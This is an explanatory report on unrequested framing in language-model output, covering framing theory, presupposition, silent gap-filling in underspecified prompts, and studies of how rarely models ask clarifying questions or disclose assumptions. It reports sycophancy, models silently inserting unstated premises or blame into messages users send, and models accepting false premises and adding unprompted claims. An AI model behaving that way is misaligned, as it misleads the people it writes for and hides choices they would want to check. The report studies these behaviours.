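# Unrequested framing in AI-generated text: how models add assumptions and angles, and how users come to accept them

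## What unrequested framing is

Unrequested framing is a premise, a problem definition or an angle in a language model's output that the user's prompt does not contain and the task does not require. Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text in response to a prompt. People use them to draft messages, summarise documents, edit their own writing and get advice. Their requests are often short and leave details unspecified, so the model fills in some of them to produce a complete text. These additions are often trivial, but some concern what caused a problem or who is to blame for it, and the user may send the text, or come to believe it, without noticing that the model added this part.

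### Frames

The idea of a frame is older than language models. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a problem about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 saw the same programmes described in deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, so the wording alone changed which option most students chose.

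*Framing* (Entman, 1993), an essay meant to clarify the word's many uses, provides the usual definition in the study of news and politics. Entman writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A writer can make a point salient by its placement, by repeating it or by tying it to a familiar symbol. What a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can do several of these four things, though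 many sentences do none.

Tversky and Kahneman held the facts constant and changed only the description, whereas Entman's frames can bring in different considerations. Most of what a model adds to an answer is framing of Entman's kind, so the 50-point swing in the disease problem is not an estimate of how much a sentence added to an email affects its reader. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

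Critics object that framing has so many definitions that the term sometimes covers everything and explains little, according to an overview of the literature by AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. The objection has some force here because any text selects something, so a usable definition has to be narrower. In this report, a frame is a way of presenting a matter that selects and stresses some aspects and so suggests how to judge it. A frame is a property of the text, so a reader can look for one without a theory of what the model "meant". It is unrequested only if the prompt does not contain it and the task does not need it.

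### Three kinds of addition

Suppose a user types, "My sister hasn't replied for a week. Write her a short note." The prompt includes the relationship and the length of the silence, but not why the sister hasn't replied or whether the user is worried, annoyed or just waiting for an answer about the weekend.

The model's note might open with "I'm sorry about our argument." The argument is an unstated premise. The prompt doesn't mention one, and the sentence takes it for granted without quite asserting it, which linguists call a presupposition. In Entman's terms, these words give a cause for the silence, put at least some of the blame on the user and present an apology as the remedy.

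Or the note might read "I want to respect your boundaries, so take all the space you need." This is a reframing because it replaces the problem the user described, a missing reply, with a different one, a limit that the sister has set and the user ought to observe. It also reverses the purpose of the message, which was presumably meant to get an answer but now excuses her from giving one.

A milder version is "Work has probably been exhausting lately." This adds a perspective by offering one possible, charitable explanation, while leaving the problem as the user described it. The user can delete the sentence without changing the rest of the note. But it still favors overwork over other explanations, such as illness, forgetfulness, irritation or a lost phone, and it would seem strange to a sister who is between jobs.

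The kinds overlap. An apology for a quarrel, for example, is partly a reframing, because it also changes what the silence is about. But the user has to do something different to catch each kind. They can catch the false premise just by remembering whether there was an argument. To catch the talk of boundaries, they have to compare two descriptions of the situation, both of which may be true. To catch the remark about work, they have to think of the explanations that the note leaves out.

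*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) contains a five-point scale for rating how far advice accepts or challenges the user's framing. The scale is written for an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores other text. A score of 5 means the advice fully accepts the user's premise and framing, and a score of 1 means it strongly challenges the premise and reframes the issue. In one sample, the user feels insecure about dating a widower who adored his late wife, and a reply that opens by telling them they are looking at this a little wrong counts as a challenge. In another, the user asks for help speaking their mind without regrets, and a reply that praises the wish to be assertive counts as acceptance. A similar rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts only challenges to the user's own framing, not challenges to a partner or friend in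 the story.

Both rubrics come from work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The concern in that work is that models reframe too little. The rubrics suit advice to the user, who can see the disagreement and argue with it. The note about boundaries is a harder case because the new description of the problem is written in the user's own voice, in a message to somebody else, and nothing marks it as a change.

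### A two-part test

Unrequested framing is any content in an answer that does not follow from the prompt and is not needed for the task.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tests entailment using 12,660 human-written peer reviews of scientific papers, nearly all from before chat models were widely available. Three models reworked the reviews, and GPT-4o then judged whether the meaning of each resulting sentence followed from the human text fully, partly or not at all. When the models were asked only to paraphrase, GPT-4o found no support in the source for 5.5 percent of the sentences by GPT-4o, 7.1 percent of those by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 8.8 percent of those by Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. A paraphrase needs no new content, so an unsupported sentence fails both halves of the test if its label is right. The labels are uncertain because they come from a single model, which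 in one case was judging its own output. The figures also do not cover the flagship models of 2026.

In another condition, the models received the paper and three to five human criticisms, which they had to develop into a full review. Between 69 and 86 percent of the resulting sentences were classified as partly supported. So when the task is to write rather than just reword, "partly" becomes the usual answer, and we learn little from the entailment question alone.

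The remaining question is whether an addition is needed, and that depends on the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about ungrounded content, which is always unwanted in translation or faithful summarisation, while other tasks have a wider scope. A note to a sister is one of these wider tasks, because no model could write it without going beyond the twelve words of the prompt. One way to test whether a sentence is needed is to delete it and see whether the rest still does what the user asked for.

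| Sentence in the note | Does the prompt entail it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I haven't heard from you this week." | Yes | Yes | The user's own content |
| "Write back when you can." | Partly | Yes, the note needs a point | Ordinary completion |
| "I'm sorry about our argument." | No | No | Unstated premise |
| "I want to respect your boundaries." | No | No | Reframing |
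| "Work has probably been exhausting lately." | No | No | Added perspective |
| "I hope you're all right." | No | Arguable | Borderline |

The last row is a hard case for the test. The user expressed no concern for the sister's welfare, and the note works without the sentence, so on a strict reading the sentence fails. Yet most people who ask for such a note would expect some warmth in it. A version without warmth would be curt and would present the silence as an offence, so no version is neutral. It seems better to count the sentence as something a competent helper would supply, partly because it does little of what Entman's frames do, since it names no cause and blames nobody. "I'm frightened that something has happened to you" would be different, because it treats a week's silence as a sign of danger.

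Developers' guidance interprets "need" in a similarly generous way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says they should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several, while one who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content changed. The document also recognises standards that users would not think to state, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. But it warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and it recommends asking for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when the user says "clean up my desktop", and it also recommends clarifying questions when an action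 depends on assumptions about intent. Both documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence of what the models do.

One of Anthropic's examples suggests how to handle borderline cases. A model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it finds, but does not have to fix them. Similarly, the model could write the sister a plain note and tell the user, outside the note, that an apology might fit if there has been a quarrel. The user gets much the same content, but can now see that the apology is a suggestion and turn it down.

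### Hallucination and the user's own framing

An added frame can be entirely accurate, unlike a factual hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it later meant content that the source did not support, even if the content was true. It now commonly means fluent text that is factually wrong. The summarisation sense survives in the term "extrinsic hallucination", and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such content can often be factually accurate. In that older sense, unrequested framing and hallucination overlap a good deal.

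Liu and colleagues propose a definition that separates them. It requires a reference world *W*, such as a source document, a database or the real world, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function *T* then labels every claim *c* in the output, given the input *x*, as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim, so unknown claims alone do not count as hallucinations.

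Judged against the real world, the apology in the sister's note is not a hallucination if the siblings did argue. It is still unrequested framing, because the user did not bring up the argument and may have had reasons not to. If they never argued, the apology is both a hallucination and unrequested framing. The remark that work has "probably" been exhausting falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, which excludes statements of likelihood unless they are falsifiable, as a stated percentage would be. The wish to respect boundaries expresses an attitude and offers little to check. A fact-checker who knew everything about the family might catch the quarrel but would probably pass the other two. Summarisation drift, in which a summary departs from its source through omission, lost qualifiers or error, is a separate fault that can occur without any new angle.

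The user's wording can also influence the model's answer. Had the user written "My sister is ignoring me", a wounded note would have followed the user's own frame, and the entailment question would show this. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 54,756 questions built from 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. The evidence stayed fixed while the question varied. For example, a person's account of a small-claims dispute might come with "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?", where "courts" is the right label. On multiple-choice items, nine open models scored 55 to 62 percent when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 percent when it named the correct answer and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. Mistral 24B and Phi-4 scored slightly higher when the question named a wrong answer than when it was neutral.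 On yes-or-no items, no model answered every version of the question correctly for even one situation.

The text tests covered models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families, without step-by-step reasoning. They included no closed models, so they don't show how large the effect is in the leading commercial systems. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) did include some closed models, up to GPT-5-mini. Its WildFrame dataset consists of 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, each with an added clause of the opposite sentiment written by GPT-4. Eleven models then judged whether each extended statement was positive or negative, and their shifts in judgement correlated with those of human annotators at 0.52 or higher. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for the clauses, so this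 was requested framing. But the remark about the sister's work also enters the note as an added clause, and in WildFrame such a clause often changed how people read a statement, even though all its original words were still there.

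## How models fill gaps in a prompt with assumptions

An underspecified prompt leaves open something the answer depends on. The request for a note to the sister is one, since a good note depends on why she has gone quiet. People often don't realise what they have left out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that three junior researchers put to a deep research agent, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. When a report disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the question. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information that the first lacked. Of these first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37 percent a precise technical term, and 33 percent a preference about the answer, such as what to compare.

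### From the gap to the answer

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) shortens a quiz question about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question could refer to many chiefs from different tribes. "Apache" is the right answer if the chief is Geronimo, but not if he is Sitting Bull. A model that replies "Apache" has to choose one reading, and its one-word reply doesn't show that there were others.

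Here the user would probably notice what was missing, but the gap is harder to see in "Who played Annie?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Different actresses played the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, but a user who knows only one version will think the question is complete and that a name alone answers it.

A model can respond to this question by assuming silently and giving the name of the 1982 actress, assuming openly by adding "in the 1982 film", or asking which version the user means. Asking takes another turn, while an open assumption adds a few words and lets someone who meant a different version notice the mismatch. A silent assumption makes for the shortest reply and does no harm if it is right, but if it is wrong, the user sees no sign of the error in the text. When the model is drafting a message, the silent assumption also becomes part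 of what the message says, so an apology for an argument can end up in the sister's note.

### Why training favours the silent guess

A grounding act is a conversational move that checks or builds shared understanding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for three kinds: clarifying questions ("Did you mean...?"), follow-up questions and acknowledgements ("I see"). They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to label the grounding acts in the human and generated messages. The generated messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act than the human ones.

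Clarifying questions were rare for both humans and GPT-3.5, however. They appeared in 3.05 percent of messages from human supporters, 3.77 percent from teachers and 0.28 percent from persuaders, compared with 0, 0.57 and 0 percent for GPT-3.5 in the same roles. Most of the absolute gap came from follow-up questions and acknowledgements, so the headline figure is weaker evidence about clarification than it seems.

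To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in the two usual stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had no measurable effect on whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people. In preference optimisation, a model learns to produce the kind of answer that a rater preferred out of two. As this stage went on, agreement with people fell for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The model asked fewer follow-up questions after this stage, but it produced more acknowledgements and its few clarifying questions did not become rarer. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on human preferences, grounding acts became less frequent, by an average of 7.0 or 12.1 percent depending on the method.

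Preference data may be one reason models fill gaps instead of asking questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral, 13.77 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35 percent of the rejected ones. These figures are only rough evidence because they include questions of every kind, but they are consistent with how such data are collected. When a rater, whether a person or a model, compares a reply that does the task with one that asks for more information, the rater never sees the better answer that the question might have led to.

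Benchmarks also encourage models to guess rather than ask, according to an argument by Kalai and colleagues that Sadi and colleagues cite. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including a question back to the user. If a guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* on average and asking earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. If the test deducted *c* points for each wrong answer, guessing would earn *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and asking would score higher whenever *p* < *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, a model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Such a penalty would reward asking but give no credit for stating an assumption. An answer that specifies "in the 1982 film" would get the same mark as one that gives only the name.

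Both explanations are plausible, and the training runs give some direct support to the one about preferences. But those runs used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed their data and methods in ways they only partly disclose.

### Recognising a gap without raising it

A model might fail to ask for clarification because it does not detect the gap. Su and Cardie tested this with 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which human annotators had marked as having several readings. They gave the questions to ten models in two ways, asking them either to judge whether a question was ambiguous or just to answer it.

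When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 flagged 15 percent. When answering the same questions, the models asked for clarification in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases. GPT-4o had the widest gap, flagging 80.3 percent of the ambiguous questions but raising the ambiguity in 0.5 percent of its answers. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 2.3 percent to 0.3 percent, although a passage about one version of Annie doesn't show which version the user had in mind.

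"Knowing" may be too strong a word for some of these models, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 61.9 percent of them, and Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear and ambiguous questions at almost the same rate, 68.2 and 69.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them better, flagging 30.4 percent of clear questions and 54.8 percent of ambiguous ones. The instructions for judging listed the ways a question can be ambiguous, and a model that looks for a second reading will usually find one. The experiment does establish that the models' answers hardly ever reflected a suspicion of ambiguity, whether or not it was correct. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

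### How often newer systems ask or disclose

Wen and colleagues studied deep research agents, in which a wrong assumption can misdirect a long search. They had GPT-5.4 mini remove scope limits, technical terms and stated preferences from the questions in three research benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. Three agents then responded to the reduced questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses into those that asked the user a question, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of about 192 responses.

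The table gives the shares, in percent, when all three sorts of detail were missing.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
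| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked for clarification with any regularity, and it did so only when the question was badly damaged. When only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7 percent of runs. Wen and colleagues call the last column "Unaware", but the label is based on what the agent wrote, and Su and Cardie's results are a reason to read it as "silent" instead.

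On ResearchQA, the reports' scores for covering what the full question needed fell by 60 to 65 percent, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. One full question was about an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs, which wasn't the user's question, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. No agent could have recovered every deleted detail, so the lower scores reflect both the missing information and the agents' failure to ask for it.

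With the details gone, more of the words in the agents' search queries came from outside the user's question, earlier searches, and the pages already retrieved. Presumably the models drew on their training to replace the missing details.

In three of four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents mainly noticed the harder gaps, which seems more likely than that stating assumptions made the reports worse.

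Sadi and colleagues found a higher rate of asking. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, in full and with the key referent removed, as in the question about the chief. Without the referent, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 percent of prompts, with rates ranging only from 31.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 35.9 percent for Qwen3-Next. They answered the other 471 times, but named the referent they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of those answers, or 5.7 percent. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1 percent with the full question to 52.0 percent without the referent. Hedging was not a reliable sign of a guess either. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" in 27.3 percent of cases without the referent and 22.3 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

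The researchers told every model in this experiment to answer "accurately and concisely" and ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting. These conditions probably discouraged both questions and caveats. The raters also initially marked many clarifying questions as wrong answers, so the researchers had to relabel 238 replies to the shortened prompts.

In these experiments, models asked for clarification anywhere from under 1 percent to about a third of the time. Much of the difference may be due to how easy the gap is to notice. "Of which tribe was this chief?" is obviously incomplete, whereas "Who played Annie?" reads like an ordinary question. The models and instructions also differed, so the higher figure does not show that models have learnt to ask more. Neither of the two later experiments tested a flagship commercial model from the autumn of 2026.

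### A case where the model chooses what to predict

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested such models on a task where a silent assumption could affect who gets help. One of their prompts describes a county's child welfare hotline. For each past call, the data record a few facts about the child, whether the county investigated, and whether somebody reported the child again within six months. Investigated families also received services such as counselling. The user asks for a program that predicts new reports, to help the county decide which future calls to investigate.

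The prompt doesn't specify which risk the program should predict. It could be the chance of a new report under past conditions, when some families got help and others did not, or the chance of a new report if the county does nothing. The county needs the risk without help because it is deciding whether to step in.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose families of type A have a 30 percent risk without help and 10 percent with it, and the county used to investigate 90 percent of them. Their recorded rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 percent. Families of type B have a 20 percent risk without help and 10 percent with it, and the county investigated only 10 percent of them, so their recorded rate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 percent. A program trained on all the records would rank type B as higher risk. The county would then turn away type A families because their recorded rate is low,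 even though it is low because the county used to help them.

*X* stands for a family's recorded facts, *Y* for the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) for the outcome without intervention. The program should estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a family with those facts, but the naive program estimates E[*Y* | *X*]. The simplest remedy is to train only on families that the county did not investigate.

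Zhang and Coston gave this task, and similar ones about patient care and job training, to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 requests per model for each prompt version. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code used the right target, and it agreed with a human author in nearly every case checked. Without guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never chose the right target in the child welfare or patient care tasks, and chose it in 20 percent of the job training answers. The five newer models, tested in late September, chose it in 23 percent of the child welfare answers, 2 percent of the patient care answers and 78 percent of the job training answers. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job training task was easier because its data are famous in research on this problem.

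The newer models differ widely from one another, which those averages don't show. The first three columns of figures below show the number of answers, out of 30, that aimed at the right target without guidance. The last column comes from a different prompt.

| Model | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment | Named an assumption when given the procedure (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 1 | 30 | 39 |
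| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 13 |

The prompt stated the purpose and mentioned the services, and Opus 5.5 usually drew the right conclusion from them in the child welfare task. A program trained on all the records still arguably follows the prompt's wording, because the prompt named the recorded outcome as the thing to predict.

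A further prompt told the models to train only on the cases without intervention and explained why. Nearly all the answers complied, which settled the choice of target but left another assumption open. The procedure works only if, among families with the same recorded facts, the county's decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. If hotline workers investigated the callers who sounded most frightened, and the data don't record how callers sounded, the remaining families are the milder cases and the program will underestimate the risk. The data must also include some uninvestigated families of every kind.

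Under this prompt, the August models named any such assumption in 2.4 percent of the answers that aimed at the right target, and the newer models did so in 21.1 percent. All 13 cases in the August group came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Disclosure depended heavily on the subject as well as the model. Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 child welfare answers but only 3 of 30 healthcare answers, while GPT-6 Astra named one in 1 of 30 child welfare answers and 8 of 30 healthcare answers. The criterion was also lenient, since a model had to name only one assumption and did not have to say whether it was plausible. When the prompt stated the main assumption, the newer models named one in every eligible answer, but they were largely repeating the user's words.

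An analyst who doesn't notice a choice the model has made may well adopt it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which expert analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 percent of comparable choices. Tools that extract the assumptions from generated code could make such choices easier to notice.

### When a guess is good enough

A model that asked about every gap would be tiresome, and models often guess correctly. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, models still answered 48 percent of questions correctly when the referent was missing, compared with 61 percent when the questions were complete. Wen and colleagues found that removing a user's stated preferences usually lowered scores only slightly, and one report on methotrexate for eczema still scored perfectly after "moderate-to-severe" was removed from the question. Models can also infer unstated requirements,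 although Zhang and Coston cite work by Yang and colleagues in which these inferences were less stable when the model or the prompt changed.

Asking has a measurable downside too. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifying and follow-up questions where needed in the emotional support conversations. Follow-up questions rose from about 11 to 42 percent of its messages, well above the human rate of 28 percent. Clarifying questions rose from 0 to 1.16 percent, but their placement matched that of human questions slightly less well than chance would predict. This result comes from an old model and doesn't measure the time or patience that misplaced questions take from a user. Still, it suggests that simply telling a model to ask more can produce the wrong questions.

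Whether a model asks a clarifying question should depend on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model's guess is right, *L* the loss from a wrong guess that nobody notices, and *q* the burden of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* > *q*. For the sister's note, *L* is modest if the user reads the draft before sending it. For a research report, *L* includes the time spent reading the whole report, working out what went wrong and running the search again. For the hotline, it includes the harm to children whom the county fails to help. No fixed rate of asking would suit all three cases, and developers' guidelines recommend questions only when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

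A model can reduce *L* by stating its assumption in one sentence, so the tiresomeness of questions is a much weaker reason for leaving the assumption unstated. In the child welfare task, GPT-6 Astra never chose the right target without guidance, but 28 of its 30 explanations raised the problem. In one, the model stated that its predictions described risk under past screening practice, not risk without services. An analyst who reads that sentence knows what to add to the request. When Zhang and Coston added a plain description of how the county would use the predictions and how its decisions might affect outcomes, and added similar descriptions to the other two tasks, the newer models chose the right target in 448 of 450 answers.

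## Premises that an answer takes for granted

A user who reads "I'm sorry about our argument" in the draft note to the sister will probably check whether the apology sounds right, and may not ask why it mentions an argument. Linguists studied sentences like this long before language models existed, and psychologists have tested how often people fail to notice the premise.

### Triggers and the negation test

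Presuppositions usually come from particular words, which linguists call triggers. A factive verb, such as "regret" or "realise", presupposes that what follows it is true. "Again" presupposes that something happened before, and a change-of-state verb, such as "stop", presupposes that something was going on. A definite description, such as "the argument" or "our argument", presupposes that the thing exists.

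| Trigger | Sentence | Negated | What both versions take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factive verb | I regret that I shouted at you. | I don't regret that I shouted at you. | I shouted at you. |
| "Again" | I've let you down again. | I haven't let you down again. | I let you down before. |
| Change-of-state verb | I've stopped blaming you. | I haven't stopped blaming you. | I used to blame you. |
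| Definite description | Our argument was my fault. | Our argument wasn't my fault. | We had an argument. |

Negation reverses what a sentence asserts but normally leaves its presuppositions in place. The last two sentences in the table differ on whose fault the argument was, but both presuppose that there was one. If the note had asserted "We had an argument", negating it would have denied that the argument happened. Presuppositions also usually survive in questions and after "maybe". Linguists call this survival "projection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the hallmark of presupposition. A speaker can still cancel a presupposition explicitly, as in "Our argument wasn't my fault, because we never had one."

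Theorists disagree about why this happens. Roberts and Simons (2023) argue in *Preconditions and Projection* that presuppositions are not part of the meaning of verbs like "know" and "stop". Listeners instead infer them from what the verb describes, since a person can stop doing something only if they were already doing it. The negation test works on either view, but it finds far more than unrequested framing because nearly every ordinary sentence presupposes something. For example, the user's prompt "My sister hasn't replied for a week" presupposes that the user has a sister.

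### How a listener accepts a premise

In Stalnaker's account of conversation, speakers and listeners share a common ground, roughly what they all accept and take each other to accept. A speaker presupposes whatever she treats as already part of it. Yet people often presuppose things their listeners didn't know. A woman can tell a new colleague that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and he doesn't object that nobody had mentioned a sister. Stalnaker explains in *Common Ground* (2002) that the colleague notices she is taking the sister for granted and trusts her to know, so the sister becomes part of the common ground before he answers.

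When a sentence needs a premise that the participants in a conversation don't yet presuppose, they begin to presuppose it, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. Lewis named this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He treated what the participants presuppose as part of a conversation's score, which he compared to the score of a baseball game. Unlike a baseball score, the conversational score tends to change so that whatever somebody has just said counts as correct play.

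Whether people accept an unstated premise depends partly on how plausible it is. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, note that a listener will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, had 120 people read 90 sentences such as "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister" and rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Daniel had a sister. Their judgements drew on both probability and context. The instructions told them to treat the speaker as honest and reliable, so the ratings don't show how people treat a premise from a source they have reason to doubt.

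The user can check what the note says about the argument against memory, but can't check a premise about the sister's state of mind that way. If the note includes "I'll give you the space you need", the user may not know whether the sister needs space, and is then in much the same position as the colleague hearing about the airport.

Models also accept premises. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German that each falsely placed a politician at another party's conference, and put each question to three models three times. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 10 percent of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 50 percent and Mistral 7B in 92 percent. Repeating the user's premise isn't unrequested framing, but one Llama answer also claimed, unprompted, that party members had criticised the politician's appearance. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

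### Do people check presupposed content less closely?

Readers probably let presupposed premises pass because a reply normally addresses the main point of a sentence. If someone apologizes for an argument, "No, it was my fault" answers the apology without questioning whether there was an argument, whereas "What argument?" interrupts the conversation. In *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) add that presupposing something signals that it is already established and that the listener needn't examine it again.

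In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the story is about Noah. The question presupposes that Moses took animals, and people responded to the part about the number. The error also depends on how similar Moses and Noah are, so it is only weak evidence about presupposition.

Loftus tested false premises more directly in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975). She showed 150 students a short film of a car accident, then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn". She asked the others about the car's speed without mentioning a barn. The film contained no barn, but a week later 17.3 percent of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7 percent of the second.

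The barn might have had this effect just because Loftus mentioned it. She tested this in another experiment with three groups of 50. The first group answered questions that presupposed objects that were not in the film, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. The second was asked about the objects directly, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and a control group was asked neither kind of question. A week later, the first group reported seeing the absent objects 29.2 percent of the time, the second 15.6 percent and the control group 8.4 percent. Presupposing an object produced nearly twice as many false reports as asking about it, though about seven in ten of the first group's answers were still correct. These were passing details in a film, and people may be harder to mislead about a quarrel of their own.

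The evidence on attention is mixed. Sieker and colleagues cite experiments in which people processed presuppositions faster and more shallowly, and others in which presuppositions persuaded people more than direct assertions did. But Garassino and colleagues cite work suggesting that change-of-state verbs take more mental effort than definite descriptions, perhaps because the reader has to reconstruct an earlier event rather than just an object. So readers probably process some triggers less shallowly than others. A reader might also work hard to understand a premise and still not question it.

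### Presuppositions in generated speeches

Garassino and colleagues compared eight real speeches, two each by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein, with eight generated ones. In February 2024, they gave ChatGPT-4 the politician's name and party, the occasion, the opening lines and a topic, either immigration or the European Union, for each real speech. They asked it to continue the speech in French or Italian for about 4,000 characters.

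They coded only what they call potentially manipulative presuppositions, which slip in an attack, praise or a contestable opinion. "Your inhuman decree", from a real speech by Schlein, is one. Two of the researchers marked the passages, settled differences by discussion and discarded any they couldn't agree on. They then independently labelled each passage's trigger and purpose. Agreement was high on triggers (Cohen's kappa of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and lower on purposes (0.43 to 0.78). They didn't measure agreement on which passages counted as manipulative, although the overall rates depend on that decision.

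The final set contained 278 presuppositions, which were more frequent in the generated speeches than in the real ones, relative to text length. Change-of-state verbs and definite descriptions together made up over 80 percent of the presuppositions in the generated speeches and about 65 percent in the real ones. ChatGPT relied more on the verbs and the politicians more on the descriptions. The researchers also counted six common verbs, including "defend", "protect" and "build", where they carried a presupposition. They found 51 cases in the generated texts (about 1.7 per 1,000 characters) and 18 in the real ones (about 0.4), which were longer. The gap varied a lot between speakers, from 17 generated cases and 2 real ones for Schlein to 13 and 10 for Macron.

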